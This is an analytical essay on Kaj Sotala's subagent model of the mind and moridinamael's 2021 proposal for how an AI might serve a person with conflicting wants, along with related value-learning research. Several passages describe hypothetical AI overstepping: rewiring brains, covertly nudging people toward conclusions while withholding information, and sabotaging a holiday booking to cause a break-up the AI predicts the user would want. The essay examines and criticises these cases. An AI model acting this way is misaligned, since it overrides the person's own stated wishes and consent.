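# Mental subagents and AI safety in the writing of Kaj Sotala and moridinamael

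## Sotala's model of the mind as subagents, 2016 to 2019

*Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* is a short post that a user called moridinamael published on 3 January 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. In it, moridinamael considers what a powerful AI should do for a person whose wants conflict. This is a question in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want of them. The post treats such a person as a collection of subagents, parts of a mind that one can usefully describe as having their own goals and beliefs. Kaj Sotala had set out a detailed version of this view on the same site. The post does not name Sotala, but moridinamael had credited Sotala's posts as one of three influences on *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, a small simulation published in May 2019. moridinamael began drafting the 2021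 post "a couple of years" before publishing it, which puts the draft near the time when Sotala was writing about subagents.

Sotala wrote a 2016 workshop paper on what human values are and, in January 2019, began a series of LessWrong posts called *Multiagent Models of Mind*. The series can be read as an attempt to solve a problem that the paper left open.

### What a utility function leaves out

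Value learning means building an AI that finds out what people value and acts on it, instead of giving the AI a fixed goal. Such an AI needs some idea of what values are. The usual candidate is a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that a consistent agent always picks the option with the highest expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utility functions from preferences, and in their sense, preferring one option to another only means that an agent would choose it. This is convenient for economists, who can model behaviour without knowing the reasons for it.

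Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that utility-based models of preference are flawed for the same reason they are convenient, which is that they leave out what happens inside a person's mind. Psychologists have long known that people's choices violate the axioms of utility theory, but Sotala considers this omission a much more serious problem. He uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. A rule that maps situations to choices can represent the first desire, which shows in what the addict does, but has no obvious place for the second.

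A children's task called "Less Is More" illustrates the same point. The child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knows that pointing at one tray brings the contents of the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway and so receive two, though they understand the rule. An observer who saw only their choices would have to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The experimenters did not report how the children felt about their repeated losses, but Sotala makes the reasonable assumption that they were not happy. If so, the children's choices did not match what they wanted, and choice data alone cannot show this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Sotala was a research associate, gives a more ordinary example in *New paper*, its announcement of the work. A student may be torn about studying for an exam, and the outcome may depend more on shifting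 circumstances than on a comparison of two numbers.

There is also a distinction between wanting and liking, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge found to depend on separate processes in the brain. Liking is close to how good something tastes, while wanting is closer to craving, and an intervention can suppress either one without affecting the other. Sotala proposes that a value learner should focus mostly on things people like, since wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture, and the caution is warranted, because plenty of people want to finish a hard project or tell an unwelcome truth without enjoying any part of it.

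The paper's own definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards. The agent receives a reward in a given state, and the state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, so a state is valuable if it reliably leads to rewarding ones. An agent that learns well also learns to group states that lead to similar rewards, even when they look different. Sotala illustrates this with a system that DeepMind trained on Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, its internal representations of two screens were close together when the screens had similar value, and far apart when the screens looked alike but differed in value.

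Human concepts serve the same purpose on this account. Our values are concepts that abstract over situations in which we were rewarded before, and we have come to value those situations for their own sake. The brain stores at least part of this value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to a concept. If affect has this role, it should shift with circumstances, and it does. For example, rats normally dislike intensely salty water but start to like it when they are short of salt. Affect also spreads backwards along chains of events. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest one.

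From this, Sotala sketches how an AI could learn a person's values. The AI would first map what the person finds rewarding, such as food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each, and use this map to rank outcomes much as the person's own brain would. For an unfamiliar scenario, it could model how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so estimate how much they would come to value it.

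The difficulty with this sketch is that the map is not guaranteed to give a consistent ranking. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions and that people reason when their intuitions deadlock. For example, abortion may feel wrong to someone when they think of the fetus and right when they think of the woman. They go back and forth, building a case for each side, until one feels right. If Haidt is correct, an AI could predict which judgment the person would reach, and even suggest considerations they would have missed.

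But what the person finally believes may depend on the order in which the dilemmas come up, because an intuition that is overridden in one may then be too weak to prevail in the next. An AI that chooses the order therefore has some power over the result, and Sotala even considers letting it nudge people toward whichever consistent set of values is easiest to satisfy. The safeguard is to judge the AI's own actions by the same standard as everything else. The AI may not rewrite a person's brain if that would go against their present values, and it may nudge them only in directions they would endorse under those values.

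The safeguard works only when "the person's present values" give a single answer. An addict who wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it may endorse the nudge in the morning and resist it at night. Sotala concedes in the paper's closing evaluation that the framework "does not fully explain the existence of internal conflicts". It can represent the addict's wish to quit as bad feeling around the idea of being a drug user, but it cannot explain why the addict keeps using. Sotala suggests that explaining this would require separate mental modules, some pursuing short-term reward and others long-term reward, with the short-term modules overpowering the long-term ones.

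### Bids, weights and protectors

In his 2019 series, Sotala returns to those modules and calls them subagents. He draws on neuroscience, meditation and Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a group of "parts". He does not require a subagent to be clever, and allows that even a thermostat is technically an agent.

Most people manage tolerably well, although one would expect chaos from a mind with many subagents that have different goals and no clear chain of command. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala (2019) tries to explain both the general order and the exceptions. Coherence here means roughly that someone who notices a better way to reach their goals will switch to it. People often do. For example, someone who is told that doing their chores in another order would save time will probably change the order.

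The mechanism comes from a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Many brain systems can send conflicting commands to the muscles, but only one can take effect at a time. In the model, each system sends the basal ganglia a bid, a signal that supports or opposes some action. Feedback loops from the basal ganglia inhibit the systems whose bids are losing, which strengthens the leading bid until one action is dominant enough to go ahead. Sotala's example is a diner in a restaurant in Jurassic Park. While the meal is going well, the hunger system's bids hold down the threat system, so the diner does not jump up for no reason. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system bids much more strongly, its bids now hold down the hunger system, and the diner runs.

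Bids do not count equally. In Sotala's account two things set the weights:

- **The situation.** Concerns that matter more at the moment, like immediate survival, carry more weight than, say, creative exploration. If a bid's strength reflects how probable it is that an action is best, and its weight reflects how much the concern matters, then the whole process approximates an expected utility calculation, although no part of the brain ever writes down a utility function.
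- **Track record.** Neuroscientists have proposed that when habit and deliberate planning disagree, control passes to whichever has been predicting more accurately. Sotala suggests that some further learning system may keep such a record for subagents in general.

Protectors, a term from Internal Family Systems, are subagents that block behaviour which once led to something painful. Their bids carry extra weight because the system puts a high value on avoiding a repeat, and they can overrule the part of the mind that makes ordinary plans. They also keep exiles, the subagents that hold the painful memories, out of awareness. Now and then an exile still sends its memory or feeling into consciousness, particularly when something in the present resembles the original event.

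Sotala uses an invented character, Eric, to show how protectors accumulate. As a child, Eric learns that disagreeing with people is unsafe, so he acquires a protector that makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. In adulthood this leaves him no time for his own needs. Saying no still feels dangerous, so the first protector stays, and a second one steers him away from situations where people might ask him for things. People still make requests, so a third protector produces exhaustion and depression, which give him a socially acceptable reason for not doing what he promised. Eventually people stop asking him to do anything important. Each new protector deals with a problem the previous one caused, and the arrangement works to some extent. Sotala thinks most people have some arrangement of this kind without much harm. It becomes seriously harmful when life is so punishing, or has changed so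 much, that one protector sets off another and leaves no room for planning.

In this model, akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, is a disagreement among subagents about what to do. When a person keeps looking at a phone while believing they should stop, the mind as a whole has not settled on stopping. Some subagents are convinced, but others have grounds for doubt, because the person does occasionally find an interesting article. Similarly, unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while the case against it comes from studies the person once read about. Sotala concludes that people can change a behaviour when the mind as a whole thinks the new one is sufficiently likely to be better, when no heavily weighted subagent blocks it, and when they have enough slack in their lives to try it.

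This explanation is attractive, but it has a weakness that matters for value learning. We mostly infer what "the mind as a whole" thinks from what the person goes on doing. If the person keeps holding the phone, we conclude that the bids for the phone won. Read that way, the theory can fit any behaviour, and it comes close to the black-box preference that Sotala rejected in 2016. Avoiding this problem requires identifying the bids and their weights separately from the action they are supposed to explain. The basal ganglia model offers some hope of doing that for simple choices, although Sotala notes that the neuroscience of such moments is only partly understood. The support for protectors and exiles comes mainly from therapy. When a reader suggested testing the ideas against dissociative identity disorder, where separate personalities are plain to see, Sotala answered that the posts were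 a first rough sketch and that wider reading would follow.

### Integration and memory

Sotala uses the word integration for anything that resolves a conflict between subagents. The mind often does this unaided, usually when it notices a contradiction, but noticing may not be enough. In a case that Sotala takes from a handbook of cognitive behavioural therapy, a depressed man called Walter judges himself harshly. He agrees when asked that he would never say such things to a friend, but admitting this changes nothing. Acting out the conversation does help. Walter has to find real arguments to persuade an imagined friend in his own position, and he ends up persuaded by them himself. On Sotala's reading, the role-play made the kinder model of the situation active enough to revise the harsher one. Gradual exposure does something similar for a person with a phobia of dogs, as the frightened subagent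 repeatedly predicts danger and turns out to be wrong each time.

Subagents can also resist accurate information. Suppose one subagent wants to stay loyal to a friend, and only a single belief keeps the others from dropping the friend. The loyal subagent has good reason to keep anyone from examining that belief, since correcting it might end the friendship. Similarly, someone might refuse to find out how pleasant heroin feels. Knowing would strengthen the bids for the drug, so the refusal protects everything else the person cares about. Resisting the truth is therefore sometimes reasonable by the person's own standards, which is a problem for any plan to cure inner conflict by supplying better information.

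The psychotherapist Bruce Ecker has proposed that lasting change happens through memory reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it temporarily open to revision before the brain stores it again. Ecker co-wrote *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, which Sotala summarised later in the series. In Ecker's procedure, a person first reactivates the old learning with cues from the situation that produced it. While it is active, they have an experience that clashes sharply with what it led them to expect, which unlocks the memory. Then, within about five hours, they take in new learning that contradicts the old or adds to it. For Eric this might mean recalling the fear of saying no, saying no to someone who takes it well, and dwelling on that outcome while the old lesson is still open to change.

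Researchers first established reconsolidation in animals, and the evidence in humans is weaker. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported that volunteers lost a conditioned fear more durably if they were reminded of it shortly before the training meant to extinguish it. Chalkia and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, with a plan registered in advance, and did not find the lasting effect. Both experiments also used fears about a day old, created in a laboratory with mild shocks, while a therapy client's memory may be decades old. The idea that therapy works through reconsolidation is therefore only a reasonable hypothesis, supported largely by clinical reports and by a resemblance between what therapists do and what the animal experiments required. Sotala's wider account could still be right if this hypothesis is wrong, because conflicting subagents might come to agree through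 ordinary learning.

### One agent or a parliament

Sotala grants that many of the examples can be explained just as well without subagents. Walter could be one agent with two conflicting beliefs, and Eric one agent with some unfortunate habits. A LessWrong commenter objects more harshly, calling agency "an unnecessary hypothesis". The commenter argues that it is enough to suppose that several motor programs can be active at once, and that talk of agents encourages people to treat parts of themselves as enemies or to negotiate with them.

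Sotala replies that a parliament is in one sense a single agent, which passes laws and can be held to them, but anyone predicting its votes will do better by looking at the members and the deals they make. The same is true of a mind whose goals interact in that way. A robot might have three subagents: one wants to bake cookies, one wants to press the robot's finger on a hot stove, and one wants only to keep the finger safe. Because the baker already votes for cookies, the safety subagent keeps the finger off the stove more reliably by voting for cookies than by voting to daydream. Reinforcement therefore teaches it to side with the baker. Describing this as an alliance or as a change in some weights gives the same predictions, but the alliance is easier for a human to reason about.

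This defends subagents as a useful description but does not show that brains contain them. Sotala acknowledged this in a comment on the suggestion that subagents are only how it looks when a single program acts on hidden, contradictory goals and beliefs. The idea seemed plausible to Sotala, who did not know how to test it against the alternative and left that part of the model undefined. The difference could matter a great deal for an AI that must learn what a person wants. If the mind contains separate parties, the AI can try to learn what each one wants. If it is a single program with contradictory goals and beliefs, there may be no definite number of parties to find.

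In the same 2019 exchange, Sotala also discussed what this means for alignment. A reader had asked whether anyone had thought about the question, and hoped that a person might turn out to be a set of fairly simple utility functions, one for each subagent, competing in complicated but predictable ways, which would be easier to learn than a single tangled function. Sotala was still working out the implications and offered fragments. One, repeated from the first post in the series, was that the terms in which people hold their values break up into "disparate models held by different subagents". These models concern clusters of experience that a person has come to class as good or bad. Knowledge about the world helps the person predict how to get such experiences. For example, knowing how friendships work can help someone feel loved, but it is not the same as feeling loved.

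Ethics is then the search for principles that all the subagents within a person can broadly accept, and for principles that the people in a society can broadly accept. Agreement within a person is harder to reach than the picture of a parliament suggests, because voting power shifts. Fear or sexual arousal gives some subagents a temporary majority, and the principles have to stop them from using it for things that the others will undo as soon as the mood passes. Sotala describes the whole process as a continuing negotiation over particular problems. On this view, asking which of two worlds is better in the abstract is like asking whether a hammer is better than a saw. The value learner of 2016 was supposed to end by ranking outcomes for the person and the world, but by 2019 Sotala doubted that ranking worlds was a particularly useful goal.

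## The January 2021 post and its proposal for serving a divided person

If a person's subagents want different things, an AI that serves the person needs a way to turn those wants into one course of action. It could add them up or try to leave as little frustration as possible. In May 2019 moridinamael tried both methods on a toy agent in *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, and both failed.

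### Two methods that failed in a simulation

The agent is a point moving on a flat plane. It does not learn, and its only preferences come from the subagents that moridinamael gives it. Each subagent has one simple preference, such as reaching a green circle or avoiding a red one. At every step the agent considers ten random moves of equal length. Each subagent reports how good or bad it expects each move to be, and the agent makes the move with the highest single report. When the agent reaches a green circle, the subagent that wanted to reach it is satisfied for a time, and then its desire gradually returns.

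Given three green circles and a mild dislike of a red one, the agent keeps travelling around the green circles, sometimes doubling back. If the dislike is strong enough, the agent never reaches the green circle beyond the red one, even though the subagent that wants to go there still exists. In another run, the agent carries a weakly attractive object, as people carry smartphones. It becomes distracted, zigzags, and returns to goals it has just reached.

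In these runs a single subagent decides each move, so two subagents that both favour going left count for no more than one. When moridinamael added the reports together instead, the agent went to a spot where no small move would improve the total, and stayed there. This does not settle what brains do, since, as moridinamael points out, two good reasons for an action seem to motivate people more than one, although 2,000 reasons to go to the gym are not 2,000 times as compelling as one.

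The other failure came from an attempt to reduce suffering, which moridinamael provisionally defined as the total pull of all the goals that the agent is ignoring at a given moment. The program searched for a new goal that would minimise this total over the agent's whole life. The most stable solution was an overwhelming aversion that made the agent flee everything it wanted. The agent hardly felt the pull of its goals when it was far from them, so ignoring them caused it little suffering. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes this as one of the "degenerate solutions" that an unfriendly AI might find for improving someone's life. One reader recognised in it their own long depression, during which they had been so averse to every action that they stopped wanting anything.

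The program shows that a method of combining wants can seem reasonable in theory and still lead to something nobody would choose. As moridinamael acknowledges, a program this small cannot prove anything about human psychology.

### The argument of the 2021 post

*Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* discusses AIs that serve people, but not AIs that are themselves made of subagents. In a note at the top, moridinamael describes the post as a draft that never reached a conclusion, published to get feedback. It seems to have received hardly any, since a stored copy of the page shows 11 points and no comments.

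For the sake of argument, moridinamael assumes that dividing a person into subagents is useful and asks readers to pretend that the subagents are real. Sotala had left open whether brains really contain them. In the post, each subagent comes from some simple past experience or human drive, and what looks like a person's choice is a consensus among subagents. moridinamael also skips the problem of finding the subagents by imagining an AI that can see them all by firing a beam of muons into someone's brain. The remaining question is which ones the AI should try to satisfy.

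The post begins with a test of whether a person really wants something. They do if they say so before they get it and would predictably say afterwards that they had wanted it. moridinamael considers this a decent first attempt at making sure that enough subagents agree. The reasoning seems to be that one subagent may control a person long enough to make them ask for something, but is less likely to be in control later, when the other subagents have felt the results. By this test, someone who orders a fifth drink and regrets it in the morning did not really want it.

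The mind as a whole rejects some subagents almost entirely. The post's examples are an inner two-year-old who wants everyone to obey immediately, and parts rooted in childhood trauma or evolved instinct that would harm the person if they got their way. An AI trying to satisfy all of someone's values should therefore probably ignore any part that is "indistinguishable from Sauron", the dark lord of *The Lord of the Rings*. In the 2019 simulation post, by contrast, moridinamael thought that a human utility function would have to cover every subagent, including stupid ones the person does not endorse on reflection.

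But an AI could easily ignore the wrong parts. Sexual desire involves much selfish and animal behaviour, so a process that discards whatever looks disreputable might discard sex as well, which moridinamael assumes nobody wants. It might discard status-seeking, striving and competitiveness for the same reason.

To tell the cases apart, the post suggests that the AI consult the subagents about each other. For each subagent, the AI checks whether every other subagent would feel good, bad or indifferent if that one got what it wanted, and adds up the reactions. It might weight them by how much suffering they involve, according to some neurological measure. If a subagent's total is very low, the AI may ignore it. moridinamael gives this procedure no name, but cross-subagent score is a convenient one. If r(B, A) is the reaction of subagent B when subagent A gets its way, then:

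score(A) = the sum of r(B, A) over every subagent B other than A

The AI would have to keep repeating the calculation, because new subagents form and old ones weaken.

According to moridinamael, some subagents disappear without any vote once a person notices them. These subagents hold deep, unexamined beliefs about the world or oneself, which govern behaviour because they do not feel like beliefs. For example, someone might always have assumed that people leave anyone who causes them trouble. Then a life event, a good therapist or a session of meditation lets the person see the belief as something their mind made up, and it disappears. moridinamael considers this a good outcome even for the subagent, which would have rejected the belief if it had known better.

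The post argues that an AI should not remove every subagent that cannot survive the truth, because doing so might drive people insane. In its example, an AI proves to someone that they are meaningless in a cosmic sense, then uses a laser to burn away the circuits that made their life feel meaningful. Even if the proof were correct, the person would have lost something they had good reason to keep.

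moridinamael therefore returns to the endorsement test and adds a condition about knowledge. The AI should work out which subagents a person would endorse removing, both beforehand and afterwards, if they knew what the AI knows. It should not simply tell them. Instead it should guide them gently toward a realisation of their own that corrects the harmful belief. The post remarks that this comes close to "mindcrime", a term for wronging conscious beings that exist only inside a computer's simulations, presumably because an AI might have to simulate a person in great detail to predict what they would endorse.

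The post's closing summary describes an AI that nudges people toward natural resolutions of the conflicts that can be fixed and tries to "do therapy" on subagents whose desires cause a lot of net suffering. As far as possible, the AI also takes into account what the whole person says, or would say, about whether they want something.

### Working the score with numbers

The cross-subagent score is the most definite part of the proposal. The numbers below, invented for this report, show how it works for a person with four subagents: Care, which is concerned for other people; Desire, which wants sex; Shame; and Spite, which wants to hurt people who have caused offence. This person grew up believing that sex is dirty, so Shame reacts very badly when Desire gets its way. Shame also gets slight relief when Spite humiliates somebody else.

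| Subagent that gets its way | Care | Desire | Shame | Spite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | +1 | not counted | −6 | 0 | −5 |
| Spite | −6 | 0 | +2 | not counted | −4 |

Desire has the lower total, so the AI drops sex before it drops spite. moridinamael wanted to avoid this mistake, but weighting by suffering does not prevent it, because the shame causes real suffering and would get a lot of weight. More generally, the score counts against whatever a person has learned to feel worst about, with or without good reason.

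The score also leaves out how much a subagent gains from getting what it wants. Suppose satisfying Desire is worth +8 to Desire, and satisfying Spite is worth +3 to Spite. If the AI counts these gains, the totals become +3 for Desire and −1 for Spite, so the score now favours sex. But this kind of rule favours any subagent that wants things intensely enough, and a part of the mind that resembles Sauron presumably wants things very intensely.

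The result also depends on how the AI divides up the mind, even when the person stays the same. If it treats Shame as two parts, perhaps shame before one's parents and shame before God, and both react exactly as Shame did, then Desire's total falls to −11 and Spite's rises to −2. If it leaves Shame whole and splits Care in the same way, Desire scores −4 and Spite scores −10, so the AI removes Spite first instead. Internal Family Systems therapy doesn't specify a correct number of parts. A handout on its key principles from the ATTC Network (2022), which trains people who treat addiction, describes the mind as having "countless Parts".

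The neurological measure that the post suggests could solve this problem. If the AI can measure suffering in the brain, then splitting Shame in two should also split its suffering, leaving −3 for each half and the same total as before. The measure would have to put the distress of different subagents on one scale, and the post does not describe one that does. The original totals of −5 and −4 would also stay the same, so the AI would still drop sex first.

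In a separate LessWrong comment, moridinamael makes a broader criticism of weighted sums that also applies to this score. Someone designing a vase wants it to be strong, light, cheap, large and beautiful. To optimise the design with the usual tools, they have to combine these qualities into one number, which means deciding how much strength to trade for lightness before seeing any vases. But people discover which trade-offs they prefer by comparing finished vases, and a human life is far more complicated than a vase. Similarly, an AI that adds up the reactions of Care and Shame has already decided how much weight to give each.

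Finally, the score measures how unpopular a subagent is within one mind, not how bad it is. In someone with very little Care, Spite might offend no other subagent and get a respectable total. One possible defense is that the post is only about how to make one person happy, or at least avoid creating a dystopia for them, and that protecting everyone else is a separate task. But then the AI would need another reason to refuse to help a contentedly cruel person.

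### Protectors, exiles and moods

Sotala's model creates a further difficulty because some subagents exist to suppress others. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, protectors keep exiles hidden even though the exiles "want" to be healed. An AI that polled the protectors would therefore find strong opposition to giving an exile what it wants, and the exile would get a very low score. But healing the exile allows the protectors to relax, so by ignoring the exile, the AI would prolong the conflict.

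Therapists who use Internal Family Systems take the protectors' opposition seriously but don't treat it as final. In the British Psychological Society's interview *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, the practitioner describes going to the protectors first and honouring what they have done, without telling them to stop. The therapist then learns what they are protecting and negotiates permission to approach the exile. A protector that would have voted no at the start may agree by the end, so the AI's result would depend on when it asked.

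The post partly answers this, because its summary recommends therapy for subagents whose desires cause suffering, whereas the earlier passage suggested that the AI might ignore them. On that reading, the AI would use a low score to find a conflict, which is a better use for it. Ignoring a subagent does not remove it, because the person still has the desire, and in the 2019 simulation moridinamael counted the goals that the agent ignored as suffering. But the therapy would have to involve the protectors as well as the low-scoring exile, and the post does not explain how an AI would do this.

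Moods cause a similar problem because each subagent's influence shifts with the situation. In the example above, Shame might react to sex with −6 after a visit to disapproving parents but with only −1 on a relaxed evening with a partner. Desire's total would then rise from −5 to 0, well above Spite's −4. Even the simulated agent's preferences changed sharply with its position and with how recently it had satisfied each goal. The AI could poll repeatedly and take an average, which fits the post's advice to keep the calculation up to date. It would still have to decide whether an hour of panic should count as much as an hour of calm, and if it can influence the person's mood, it can also influence the average.

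### Relying on the person's own verdict

The proposal's best protection is its reliance on what the whole person says. If the person in the example says beforehand that they want a sex life and is glad of it afterwards, that counts strongly against dropping Desire, whatever the score. The endorsement test also blocks some of the worst things an AI could do, because it requires approval both before and after. An AI might rewire someone to be delighted with the rewiring, but that delight is not enough if they would have refused beforehand. The test would also stop the cure for suffering found in the 2019 simulation, since hardly anyone would agree to spend their life fleeing from everything they love.

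The same requirement rules out some good changes. Someone with a severe phobia of dogs may refuse gradual exposure, yet be grateful for the rest of their life if they went through with it. The treatment fails the test because the person says no beforehand. The same might happen with someone who rejects therapy or resents being made to stop drinking. The test cannot distinguish these cases from the rewiring, because in both the person says no at first and yes later.

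A defender of the post could reply that the AI should consider what the person would say if they knew what it knows. An informed version of the person with the phobia might well accept the treatment. This is sensible, but it weakens the protection, because the informed version's opinion exists only as the AI's prediction. Nobody can question that version, whereas the actual person can contradict an AI that misreports what they said. The AI is also supposed to withhold what it knows while guiding the person toward an insight. The person may later be pleased with the insight and feel that they reached it by themselves, without ever having had the chance to refuse the guidance. Researchers have since made more formal studies of AIs that change people's preferences.

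In Sotala's model, speech is an action like any other and results from the same competition between bids, so a person's stated verdict may not represent the whole person. Sotala's character Eric has a protector that makes him agree to everything. If an AI asked him whether he wanted something, he would say yes, and if it asked afterwards whether he had really wanted it, he would probably say yes again.

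## Later work on learning what a conflicted person wants, 2022 to 2026

The AI in the 2021 post finds a person's subagents by scanning their brain. Without a scan, an AI would have to infer them from what the person does and says. Researchers have studied this problem, mostly without using the word "subagent". They have also asked which side an AI should take in an inner conflict, and whether it may end the conflict by changing the person.

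### Finding the parts without a brain scan

An earlier theorem shows a limit on what an AI could learn by watching a person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two components. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner p turns R into behaviour, and contains everything about how the person decides, including their biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy π, a rule that fixes what the person does in each situation. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

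Even if the AI can perfectly predict what the person will do (their policy π), it cannot determine what they want, because every reward function is consistent with that behaviour. For any reward function R, there is a planner that produces π regardless of R. Whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

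Armstrong and Mindermann find that having the AI prefer simpler explanations does not help it rule out a silly planner like that. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and some of the shortest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, they want to do exactly what they do at every moment, so they never make a mistake. In a third, they hate everything they do and always choose what they hate most. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation also has to describe particular goals and biases. The sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the goals are reversed and the planner is reversed to match. This part of the argument is not a full proof, since program length depends on the programming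 language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable for the purpose.

For an addict, the theorem means that "wants the drug and gets it" and "wants to quit and fails" fit the same behaviour. Modelling the mind as subagents cannot remove this ambiguity. It adds more possible explanations, because a model with many subagents and a rule for weighing their bids includes, as its simplest case, a mind with one goal and one planner. The AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and it cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. A brain scan would provide evidence that the theorem does not cover, but someone would still have to decide which circuits count as goals and which as errors.

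In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) openly make this kind of assumption. They model a social media user as having an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2", and treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. They compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be doing the opposite of what the guest wants, although refilling a bowl of salad would be fine.

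The user in the model looks at posts one after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of a post to system 2, while system 2 is still interested.
- **W** is the value to system 2 of spending the same time elsewhere.
- **q** is the probability, after each post, that system 2 still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that a post appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next post automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

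System 2 stays interested for 1/(1−q) posts on average and gains v−W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but cannot do so until a post fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1−p) posts on average, and each one wastes time worth W. Therefore:

expected number of posts = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative. Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, and that the platform makes its posts steadily more moreish:

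| p | Posts per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

If a platform measured only session length, its results would appear to keep improving until the user suddenly left. This would happen even though the platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, because it cannot tell which kind of long session it is producing. With p = 0 and q = 8/9, sessions would also average nine posts, but welfare would be 9 instead of 1.

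Moreishness is not always bad, since tempting posts may also be better posts. If v rises with p, as in v = 2 + 0.8p, welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the reflective self is right. In the earlier example of a person who grew up believing that sex is dirty, the shame might well belong to the reflective self. Under the model, the shame would then count as what the person really wants.

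Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how much Twitter users' clicks differ from their stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm predicts what people will engage with. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

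Overall, they liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47) and hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. So what people click on does differ from what they say they want, but the difference is modest and concentrated in politics.

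Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by what the person said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and less partisan content, but partisanship fell mainly because there were fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side decreased, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The re-ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so the results might differ in a real feed. The findings suggest that people can be partisan on reflection as well as on impulse, which complicates proposals to let the reflective self decide.

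Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied people's general values on the same platform, now called X. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, they surveyed 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. They compared how the values ranked in each, with a correlation of 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

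Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Posts they replied to matched much less well, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter released in 2023, the algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual behaviour come from only 149 people. If the pattern holds, an AI could learn more about someone's values by treating a repost and an angry reply as different kinds of evidence, but it would again have to assume which behaviour expresses the real person.

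### Taking sides in an inner conflict

An AI that correctly identified the conflicting parts of a person would still have to decide what serving that person means. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that most alignment proposals contain an unstated answer, and that each answer is flawed in some way. They picture a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. The parts may or may not be worth describing as agents.

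An AI could side with the output of the mechanism, meaning whatever the person ends up asking for. For example, someone might ask for help being more productive at work. The AI notices that they give a lot of attention to friends, family, sport and art, and would work more if they stopped caring about these things. A clever AI may realise that the person doesn't want this, but it does what they asked.

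Alternatively, the AI could side with the parts and replace the person's own way of weighing them with a better one. Suppose someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that the person stays in the relationship only because they fear living alone. It therefore books somewhere horrible, to cause the break-up the person would choose after enough thought.

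The 2021 post combines both approaches. Its endorsement test relies on what the whole person says, while its cross-subagent score uses a sum in place of the person's own way of settling conflicts. This may be why the test and the score can give sharply different results in a case like shame and sex.

An AI might also learn to represent the entire system, including its parts and mechanism, and then think faster and further than the person can. Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that the result would stay close to what the person originally wanted, because some values are harder to compute than others and might not grow in proportion. They raise a similar worry about a theorem by Andrew Critch. Critch proved that if a machine serves several parties with different beliefs, and no party could do better without another doing worse, the machine must over time give more weight to whichever party's beliefs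 best predict what it observes. Sotala had suggested that the brain itself gives subagents more weight when they have a good record of prediction. This seems right for a phobia of dogs, but a part that cares about something important and understands the world badly would also lose influence, which Kulveit and Hadshar call "somewhat cruel".

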